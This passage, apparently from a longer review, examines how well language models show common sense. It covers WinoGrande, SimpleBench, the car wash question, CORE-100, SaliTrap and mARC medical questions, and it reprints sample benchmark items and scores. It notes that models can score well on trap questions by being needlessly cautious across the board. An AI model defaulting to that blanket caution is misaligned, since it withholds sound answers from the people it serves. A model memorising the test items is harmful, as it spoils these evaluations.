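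Kocijan's co-authors include Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the original challenge. The group concluded that models had beaten it without showing that they had common sense. In their view, the designers had wrongly assumed that a program must need common sense to interpret a pronoun because people seem to use it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding.

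In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found some direct evidence of such tricks by deleting both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A model still chose the right noun 61 percent of the time. No reader could do that by understanding the fragment, so the original sentences must have contained accidental clues. The same model got only 53 percent on WinoGrande, so the filtering had evidently removed most of these clues.

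Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when the model got both sentences in a pair right, which lowered its score on the original challenge from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. Nearly all of this drop is expected from requiring two correct answers instead of one, since a model with an independent 89.7 percent chance on each sentence would get both right about 80 percent of the time.

The high-scoring model had trained on WinoGrande's questions. Elazar and colleagues' most damaging finding was that, without this training, every model they tested performed at chance when both answers had to be right. Models that had the training apparently learned much of what they needed from it and little from general text. This no longer holds for larger models, since GPT-4 got its 87.5 percent after seeing only a few examples.

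A model's training data may also include the test questions. One large collection of training text contains 58 percent of the original schemas. Gevers and colleagues therefore reworded the WinoGrande questions, moving the blank to the end of each sentence, and all the models they tested did worse. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 percent. Their other tests suggested that memorisation had little to do with the drop, and they concluded that WinoGrande makes models look better than they are.

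Rewording the questions also changed the scoring, however. With the blank at the end, no words follow the noun, so the score depends on the probability of the noun itself. That probability misled full scoring in the trophy example, and it could explain part of the drop. Larger models still did better on the reworded questions, which is some evidence in the models' favour. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters got 58, 62 and 70 percent.

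### SimpleBench

Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any large set of small, similar questions could test common sense properly. SimpleBench also uses short questions, but they are more varied and deliberately misleading. It began as a project by Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark in *SimpleBench* as 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and trick wording.

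Here is an invented question in a similar style. Ana puts seven grapes on a plate, adds twice that number and eats four. She then turns the plate upside down over the sink to read the maker's name, and carries it to the table. How many grapes are on the plate when she puts it down? The arithmetic gives 17, but the correct answer is zero because the grapes fell into the sink when she turned the plate over.

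Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The figures below come from SimpleBench's pages, except Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which Doroshenko lists in a digest of benchmark results.

| Model | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 76.4% |
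| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable | 2026 | 81.9% |
| Average of nine people | – | 83.7% |

On SimpleBench, GPT-4o scored barely above the 17 percent or so expected from guessing. GPT-4o mini scored below it, so the wrong options must be attractive. Within two years, models were avoiding most of the tricks that had fooled earlier ones.

The project's page lists Claude Fable as the top model, just below the human average. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, describes a later version of the leaderboard, from September 8, 2026. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 percent, both above the human average, but Tabbit says it could not recheck the figures at their source.

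It matters little which version is right, because the human average is too imprecise to separate them. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, so the true average could be from 79 to 89 percent. Differences between the nine people widen that range. Before the project had this figure, Philip wrote in *Simple Bench* that English speakers could score over 90 percent. The best models now score roughly the same as ordinary people on this test, and nobody can say which score higher.

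### Whether predicting text instils common sense

Lenat built Cyc by hand because writers leave out what everyone knows. A system can still learn many of these unstated facts from text, because what writers do say is consistent with them. Novelists don't explain that dead people stay dead, but after a character dies, they describe the funeral and the arguments over the furniture, and the character no longer comes down to breakfast. A model that hasn't learned this pattern will give too much probability to sentences in which the dead character does.

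Training penalises such mistakes. For each word, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next. Suppose that when an object doesn't fit in a container, writers are equally likely to describe either one. They call the object "big" nine times out of ten and "small" otherwise, and for the container these proportions are reversed. A model that doesn't distinguish the object from the container can do no better than give each word a 50 percent chance, for an average penalty of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). A model that does distinguish them gives the likelier word a 90 percent chance, which lowers the average penalty to 0.47 bits.

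One sentence about a trophy makes almost no difference to a model, but Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about size apply to a picture on a page and a quart of milk in a bottle. A model can't store every sentence about containers separately, so the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn what they have in common. Doing this across everything people write about would give the model much of what Lenat's team had tried to enter by hand, without anyone having to think of it first.

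Trinh and Le found some early support for this idea in stories. They collected nearly a million web pages that shared the most words with the test questions, though not the answers. Most were stories with long chains of events, including one about a boy who keeps whipping a pony that won't jump a gate. A single model trained on these pages got 62.6 percent on the schemas, slightly more than an ensemble of ten models trained on other text. Models may learn cause and effect well from stories, although the overlap in vocabulary could also have helped.

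The trend on SimpleBench is stronger evidence. The project kept its questions private at first and has published only some since, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise from 18 to 82 percent. Developers could have trained their models on similar trick questions, as earlier researchers did with WinoGrande, but SimpleBench's questions vary so much that such training would help only a model that could apply it to new situations.

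Scale can't fully explain the scores. OpenAI trained o1-preview to work through a problem in writing before answering, and it scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. But o1-mini, a smaller model with the same kind of training, got only 18.1 percent. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering raised its score by just 1.5 points, from 44.9 to 46.4 percent. Training in reasoning evidently helps some models, but longer reasoning can't make up for a small model's missing knowledge.

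### What text may leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins, the computer scientist Simon Thorne and two colleagues argue that reading is the wrong way to acquire human knowledge. Their 2026 paper, which Shipton summarises in *AI makes mistakes because of its lack of human knowledge, says report*, lists 13 weaknesses of language models. People learn through upbringing, schooling and membership of communities, which teach them facts and how to judge whether a source is reliable, when the evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. The researchers think language models lack this foundation and instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have good grounds.

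This goes too far as an account of everyday knowledge in general. A toddler learns that big things don't fit into small ones by trying it, with little help from a community, and models now answer such questions well without having tried it or grown up in a community. Much of what communities teach also leaves traces in writing, such as teachers' corrections and reviewers' complaints. Developers add more when they train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. To prove that models can't learn what growing up among people teaches, Collins, Thorne and colleagues would need to show that text and later training leave it out, not just that models didn't grow up that way.

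The argument is more convincing about whether a model signals uncertainty, which matters more for handing cases over. SimpleBench can't measure this because its instructions require the model to finish with one of six letters, so a guess would get the same score as a high-confidence answer with the same letter.

Models also do much worse than people when the clues are visual. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an October article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports the results of a test called Humanity's Sixth Sense. Its 522 questions about pictures and videos ask, for example, whether a car will fit between two parked ones, or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1 percent. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent, and the median was 30.9 percent. The test's developers attributed 94 percent of the errors to missing something in the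 image and 5 percent to faulty logic. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help.

This suggests that the models' errors come from poor vision rather than a lack of common sense, but the two are hard to separate. Someone who can tell who is in charge of a meeting knows to watch where the others look before they speak. A model that misses those glances may have poor vision, or it may not have learned that glances matter. The fire lieutenant used the same kind of skill when he noticed that the room was oddly quiet.

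### Fair comparisons with people

Collins, Thorne and colleagues compare models with what people can do at their best. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements*, argue that such comparisons can overrate people and underrate models. They re-examined a study in which people had easily beaten language models at understanding short, simple statements. An earlier version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), reports that people did this well only when they could reread the text while answering. When they couldn't, they scored mid-range among the models.

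People and the weaker models also tended to get the same questions wrong. For example, if Ann kissed Bob, it is natural to assume that Bob kissed Ann, but that doesn't follow, and a strict marker would count it as a mistake. Goldberg and colleagues also found that the original study had marked some of the models' answers too harshly.

This is a good reason to distrust an unmeasured human score of 100 percent. But the experiment tested whether readers had understood a statement, which is easier than noticing that the grapes have fallen into the sink. For expert work, the condition that favoured people is also the realistic one. A doctor can reread a patient's notes, so a hospital choosing between a doctor and a model should want to know how well the doctor does with the notes at hand.

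It should also want to know whether the model gives the same answer every time. A SimpleBench score of 82 percent could come from a model that always fails the same questions, or from one that fails different questions on each run. Users could learn to avoid the first model's weaknesses, but would have to check everything the second one did. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a test of this in November 2026, with 544 elementary questions that a model should get right on every attempt, even when the questions are varied slightly.

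SimpleBench also gives models more help than a real case would. Its instructions, as reproduced by Epoch AI, tell the model to "always pick the most realistic answer", and the right answer is always among the six options. Both are hints to picture the situation before answering. A user who casually asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to the car wash gives no such hints. Researchers have since used that question to test whether models recognize without prompting that the car has to be there.

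## The car wash question: knowing a fact and failing to use it

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Only driving works, because the car has to be at the car wash.

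The question contains a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that any workable answer must meet. Language models have surely learned from text that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. If so, a model that recommends walking fails to use a fact it has learned. Brachman and Levesque think AI research neglected this kind of failure.

### The first results

A few days later, Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* on asking 53 models the question with no other instructions. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

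| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama models |

Most of the wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an automatic wash would require driving the car in, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on the first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the extra food pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs it repeated this argument but recommended walking each time.

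Wunderlich also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some of the 2,850 people who chose walking probably tapped a button without reading. But if all of them did, and careless tappers picked each button equally often, another 2,850 people must have tapped "drive" without reading. That would be 57 percent of everyone surveyed, which seems too many, so some people probably made the same mistake as the models.

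Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to find cases that a person should review, since inconsistent answers suggest that the model is unreliable. On the car wash question, this would have flagged the 15 models that were sometimes right, but not the 33 that were wrong every time.

Being right every time doesn't prove much either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from an older generation, chose driving in all ten runs, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in four. The small model may have used the fact that the car had to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. To find out, someone has to ask it a similar question where the right answer is to walk.

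### How distance moves the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, made this comparison with a coffee shop. Someone who wants a coffee should walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one, but someone who wants a clean car should drive whatever the distance. The researchers asked seven models both questions at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres.

They ran the models on their own computers, so they could read off the probability each model gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its answer. From these they calculated a score:

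s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". A score of 4.9, for example, means that "walk" is about 134 times as likely (e^4.9 ≈ 134). If a model reasoned correctly, its curve for the car wash would be a flat line below zero, because "drive" is the right answer at every distance. Its curve for the coffee shop would start above zero and fall as the distance grew.

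| Model | Car wash: score at 10 m | Car wash: first distance at which it prefers driving | Coffee shop: score at 10 m | Coffee shop: first distance at which it prefers driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | 1 km | +26.7 | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | 2 km | +8.4 | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | 1 km | +6.1 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 10 m | +0.9 | 500 m |

None of the seven models produced a flat line. Each model's car wash curve fell with distance much as its coffee shop curve did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The goal of washing the car did lower the whole curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. The models therefore treated the purpose of the trip as one reason to drive, to be weighed against the short distance, when it should have settled the question.

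GPT-OSS-120B was the only model of the seven that preferred driving at the original distances. But its preference for driving also grew with distance, which should not matter if the reason for driving is that the car must be there. It was right because its preference for walking was weaker to begin with, and even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, it was barely inclined to walk. In Wunderlich's test, which also required a written reason, it chose driving only once in ten tries.

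Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question to see which mattered more. Changing the distance nearly always affected the score more than changing the purpose of the trip, but the ratio between the two effects ranged from 0.5 to 38. The ratio depended heavily on the replacement, since "100km away" is a much larger change than "not far from my home". An earlier version of the paper reported only ratios from 8.7 to 38. The revised version treats the ratios only as a rough ranking.

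The models handled some other hidden constraints better. When the question was how to get a large purchase home, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. Five of six never chose a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, however much it would save.

The models could be extremely confident when wrong. With the car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-4B gave "walk" about a million times the probability of "drive". A system that hands a case to a person only when the model's confidence is low would not have handed this one over.

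### Recognising when a constraint applies

To test this more widely, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, which contains 100 everyday choices, each in two versions. In the active version, a hidden constraint rules out the tempting option. The removed version changes a few words to lift the constraint, which makes the tempting option the better one. In an invented pair of this kind, someone decides whether to walk or drive to the garage across the street. They need to drive if the garage is putting new tyres on the car, but can walk if they are only going to choose the tyres.

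Let pA be the share of a model's answers that pick the action the constraint requires (here, driving) when the constraint applies. Let pR be the share that pick this same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

The share of correct answers is pA on the active version and 1 − pR on the removed version. Paired accuracy is the average of the two, which simplifies to (1 + S)/2.

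In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its paired accuracy was 1.82/2, or 0.91. GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, which gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a paired accuracy of about 0.81. The table adds results from the same month for some of the other models, along with two imaginary models.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
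|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Always picks the cautious action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always picks the tempting action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

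Suppose a model has learned only that short questions about errands tend to be traps, so it always picks the less convenient option. It would get every active question right, and would therefore score perfectly on a test made up entirely of such questions, like Wunderlich's. But its selectivity would be zero and its paired accuracy no better than a coin toss, because it picks the same option whether or not the constraint applies.

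Real models do this to some extent. All ten models in the study scored higher on the active versions alone than on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the active versions but fourth on the pairs. Excessive caution is also a problem in expert work. A program that admitted every pneumonia patient would never send a dangerous case home, but it would not help a hospital decide whom to admit.

Paired questions also offer some protection against memorised answers. The car wash question became so famous that later models may have trained on it. A model that had learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up would get the original question right, but would also wrongly tell someone to drive there to pick up a gift card.

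The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, which is probably a little too high because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. DeepSeek V4 Pro still scored slightly higher, at 0.876, so by July 2026 the best model was about as selective as trained raters on these questions. Scores on SimpleBench have risen steadily, so the models of autumn 2026, which the study didn't include, probably do better.

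Questions of the car wash type were still the hardest. In 16 of CORE-100's scenarios, an object has to be at the destination. The ten models met this constraint in 73 percent of their answers on average, compared with 92 percent or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 met it in 47 percent, and nearly all its mistakes on the active versions came from these 16 scenarios. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got this type right essentially every time, so not all language models have this weakness.

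Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found the same weak spot with 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. In March 2026, eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40 percent on questions of this kind, which tied for the lowest score of any category. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3 percent, and GPT-4o scored 39.7 percent. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for humans but didn't test any people. More than a quarter of people failed the car wash question, so this claim needs checking. Three of the questions got no correct answers from any model, and people might struggle with those too.

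Tang used a language model to mark the answers, as many researchers do. Li and colleagues found that such markers can make the same mistake they are supposed to detect. They had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions included only the question, the right answer and the response being marked, it marked all 480 correctly. When the instructions also described the hidden constraint, it still enforced that constraint on versions of the questions where it had been removed, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to them as wrong.

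### Whether the models have the knowledge

The simplest way to find out whether a model lacks a fact is to ask for it, and Jo came close to doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model recommended walking in all 20 trials of the plain question. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of them. Jo admits that this follow-up nearly gives away the answer, but a model could hardly have used the hint without knowing how car washes work. In about a tenth of the failures across Jo's experiment, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

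*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work. Each request is padded with about six numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel, at no more than 8 kilograms a load, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another, the user plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results are already out.

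To pass, a model has to point out the problem instead of doing the calculation. In July 2026, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent, and eight of the models passed fewer than 30 percent.

These scores make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tested each request on strong models and kept it only if it produced a failure. If a model handled a request correctly, they had another model rewrite it to hide the problem better. They say SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses appear in everyday use.

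The marking is also strict. Wu and colleagues count it as a failure if a model warns that the funnel won't hold sand but then works out the number of trips anyway. This rule accounts for much of the difference between some models' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 carried out the impossible task as if nothing were wrong about equally often, in 31 and 29 percent of cases. But GLM-5.1 gave a warning and then did the task anyway in 44 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, so it passed only 27.1 percent.

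Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four of the models had given a warning and carried on. They removed the story and the numbers, stated only the impossible part, and asked whether it was feasible. The models now gave the right answer in 90 to 97 percent of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge, and that the way the task is presented suppresses it.

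This experiment supports their conclusion less than it seems to. The models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so they clearly had the relevant knowledge. To test the claim, Wu and colleagues would have had to repeat the experiment on cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, and they didn't. They also included no true statements, so a model that answered "not feasible" to everything would have scored 100 percent.

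Still, their conclusion is probably right about most of the failures. It is hard to believe that a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't know that a funnel has a hole in the bottom. The models also failed more often when a request contained more numbers, which fits distraction better than ignorance, since extra numbers don't remove knowledge about funnels.

The chess masters in the Einstellung experiments likewise found the short win once the familiar one was gone. Their familiar solution did work, though, whereas walking to the car wash achieves nothing. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe a general tendency in language models to stick to learned patterns when the situation has changed. They link it partly to training on next-word prediction, which favours completing a common pattern over thinking about the case at hand,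 and advice to walk short distances is a common pattern.

### Whether instructions or extra thinking help

If a model already has the knowledge, developers may be able to get it to use that knowledge without retraining, for instance by giving it more time to think. Tang tested two models with and without extended thinking, which raised overall scores only slightly, from 77.3 to 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7 to 74.0 percent for GPT-5.4. On questions like the one about the rental car, GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.7. But each category has only five questions, and Tang's totals imply three answers to each. Out of 15 answers, GPT-5.4 got two more right and Claude Opus 4.6 got one fewer, which is too small a difference to show whether extended thinking helps with hidden constraints.

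Better instructions looked much more promising at first. In February 2026, Jo tried several additions to the car wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the distance to 100 metres and testing each addition 20 times.

| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| The role, plus the STAR method | 85% |
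| The role, the facts and the STAR method | 95% |

STAR, a technique for answering job interview questions, requires the model to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Jo thinks stating the task makes the difference. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures. A language model chooses each word partly based on what it has already written, so once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, it tends to recommend driving.

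One of the facts in the third row was that the car was parked in the driveway at home. These facts helped much less than STAR, which supplied none. This is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the information it needed but wasn't using it.

A follow-up that March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), reported that the method can stop working inside a real product. Jo develops InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews. Its instructions to the model had grown to more than 60 lines and contained the same STAR method along with many other rules, such as "Lead with specifics". With the short instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials. With the long ones, it did so in none of 20 trials for one user profile and six of 20 for another.

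Jo blames instructions that lead the model to answer before it reasons. In one response, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps, recognised that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving. A user who read only the first line would have got the wrong advice.

This explanation is believable, but Jo's experiment doesn't rule out others. The long instructions also contained more distractions and gave the model the role of a job candidate, and Jo tested no instructions between 10 and 60 lines long. Jo didn't ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without any instructions, so the model may not have needed STAR to get 100 percent.

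Wu and colleagues raised scores on SaliTrap by adding one paragraph, an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could really do the job, and to stop if they couldn't. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9 to 57.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 percent. But every item in SaliTrap is impossible, so we can't tell from these scores whether the same paragraph makes a model reject plans that would work. Jo's experiments have the same gap, because driving was always the right answer.

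When Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, using both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios, most of the benefit disappeared. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal down into steps or resources. Six of the 12 combinations lowered selectivity. Only one improvement remained statistically significant after correction for the 12 comparisons. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal down raised its selectivity by just 0.04.

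Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions had almost no effect on its answers when a constraint applied. When no constraint applied, the instruction increased the share of needlessly cautious answers by 5 percentage points. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable did far more damage. It cut the model's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, almost entirely by making it needlessly cautious.

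An average misled the researchers in their earlier benchmark of 500 questions. Asking Llama 4 Scout for necessary conditions seemed to help, raising the share of questions it got right ten times out of ten from 51.2 to 57.8 percent. But its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent on questions with an active hidden constraint, which the instruction was supposed to improve. The overall gain came from questions whose constraint the researchers had removed, where its score rose from 28.4 to 58.2 percent. GPT-5.4 improved on both types in that benchmark, so the instruction doesn't hurt every model.

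Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0 percent on Jo's question, so it had plenty of room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 already got every active scenario in CORE-100 right, so no instruction could have raised its score. GPT-5.4 is more informative, because it still failed about half the time when an object had to be at the destination. Jo's method had corrected this kind of mistake in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But each of the three instructions raised GPT-5.4's share of correct answers on the active scenarios by only 0.4 percentage points, whereas removing those mistakes would have raised it by about 8.

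Li and colleagues didn't test STAR, and they tried only one wording of each instruction. STAR might do better on pairs, since a model that has to write down the task could write "get the gift card" as easily as "get the car washed". For now, a hospital or company that wants to rely on such an instruction should test it together with all the other instructions its system uses, on both ordinary and strange cases.

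## Medical exam questions that punish the routine answer

Unlike the car wash question, the medical questions in mARC (medical abstraction and reasoning corpus) state the decisive fact openly, but they surround it with details that suggest a routine answer. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and elsewhere wrote them to test whether language models show the Einstellung effect, as chess players do when a well-known checkmate keeps them from finding a shorter one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*.

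### The patient without a brain

One mARC question describes a drowsy patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. People on these drugs bleed easily, so a doctor would normally suspect bleeding in the brain and order a CT scan of the head. But this patient has anencephaly, which in the question means having no brain. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) wrote out the reasoning in logical notation. In words, it is roughly:

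- A drowsy patient on anticoagulants may well have a brain bleed.
- Nobody can have a brain bleed without a brain.
- A patient with anencephaly has no brain.
- Therefore this patient doesn't have a brain bleed.

The link between anticoagulants and bleeding is a rule of thumb, and the certainty that this patient can't have a brain bleed overrides it, so a CT scan would be pointless. The right choice is to get more clinical information, starting with how long the patient has been drowsy, since the drowsiness may not be new.

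OpenAI's GPT-4o got this question wrong. Its answer gave an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a reason the patient might have a bleed. The answer left out that someone without a brain can't have a normal EEG.

Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading and an amputated limb. Doctors usually respond to a doubtful reading by measuring again. OpenAI's o1 also proposed this, but on the forehead, with special cuffs that don't exist. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake. In a third question, about a patient who seems unconscious, GPT-4o failed to choose the obvious first step of trying to wake them.

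### How the test works

mARC has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Kim and colleagues built three kinds of trap into them. Some questions contain a fact that rules out the routine answer, like the missing brain. Others give too little information to justify any treatment. The rest include a measurement close to the level at which doctors normally act, along with a reason why that level doesn't apply to this patient. An invented example would be a slightly low oxygen reading in someone whose lung disease keeps it permanently low.

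In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more clinical data. Each question needs only knowledge that medical students learn early, and at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new graduate could reasonably answer it. Wrong answers are therefore less likely to come from a lack of medical knowledge.

Five physicians (three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist) took the test and averaged 66 percent. They had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, and the questions also covered fields such as eye disease and obstetrics. With so few people, the average is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval, 55 to 75 percent).

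The questions are also very artificial. Babies with anencephaly usually die within days of birth, so a doctor is very unlikely to treat someone with the condition who is drowsy and taking anticoagulants. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors won't meet such cases. They designed the questions to expose weaknesses in reasoning, not to predict how often a model would fail in a clinic.

### From 52 to 75 percent

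Kim and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52 percent, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50 and o1 at 48. All were significantly worse than the physicians. Some small models scored below the roughly 20 percent expected from guessing, and several models specially trained on medicine scored close to zero because their answers went off topic.

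By January 2026, Shidara and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, had tested newer models that reason at length before they answer. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent. The scores of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores. GPT-5.1 also got the blood pressure question right, choosing to treat the patient based on their condition instead of looking for somewhere else to measure.

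The finding of "no significant difference" is weak because it rests on only five physicians, the same five as before. If doctors in general would average 75 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 has only caught up with them, but if they would average 55 percent, it is far ahead and DeepSeek-R1 had almost caught up a year earlier. The models' improvement is much clearer than how they compare with doctors. Some of that improvement could come from memorised answers, because Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, but the stronger models also explained correctly why the routine answer was wrong.

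### The questions most physicians missed

On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five physicians answered wrong. The five physicians averaged 36 percent on these questions and 73 percent on the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 reliably got 11 of the 20 right, meaning it chose the correct answer in at least 11 of 15 attempts. It was reliably wrong on five and inconsistent on four. The five best models were reliably right on 55 to 70 percent of the 20 questions. Shidara and colleagues conclude that such models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people.

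The physicians' results don't support that conclusion, because they look almost exactly like what chance would produce. Suppose all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician independently had a 34 percent chance of missing any of them. About 22 questions would then be missed by at least three of the five physicians, and the group would average 35 percent correct on those. The actual figures were 20 questions and 36 percent. The physicians' mistakes may have coincided by chance rather than because of a shared habit.

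DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this explanation. It averaged 51 percent on the 20 questions and 52 percent on the whole test, so the questions were apparently no harder for a model than the others. Selecting questions because physicians had missed them also guaranteed that the physicians would score poorly. A fair comparison would include the physicians' scores on the questions the models missed.

### Whether repeated answers give a warning

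In both studies, the researchers put each question to each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between attempts to vary the wording without changing the medical problem. They used agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. A model that gives the same answer in 14 of 15 runs has a confidence of 14/15, or 93 percent.

To compare confidence with accuracy, they calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For an answer given with 93 percent confidence, the squared difference is 0.86 if the answer is wrong and 0.005 if it is right. A model that is always certain but right half the time scores 0.5, while one that always gives 50 percent confidence scores 0.25.

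The models in the first study were overconfident, and the small models were worse than the large ones. Shidara and colleagues found better Brier scores in the newer models and concluded that agreement was informative enough to help decide which cases to hand over. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that is always certain would improve from 0.5 to 0.25 by raising its accuracy from 50 to 75 percent, without getting any better at detecting its own mistakes. It would be more useful for a hospital to know how many wrong answers it would catch at a given level of agreement, which their paper doesn't report.

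Suppose a hospital asks a model each question several times and passes the question to doctors when the answers disagree. The model gets 75 of 100 questions right. It gives almost the same answer every time on 70 of them, and 60 of those answers are right. Its answers vary on the other 30, and only 15 are right. If the doctors get 66 percent of these 30 right, the total rises from 75 to about 80. If they find the same questions hard and get only 36 percent right, it falls to about 71. Either way, ten wrong answers never reach the doctors because the model repeated them, as many models did on the car wash question.

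### One changed finding

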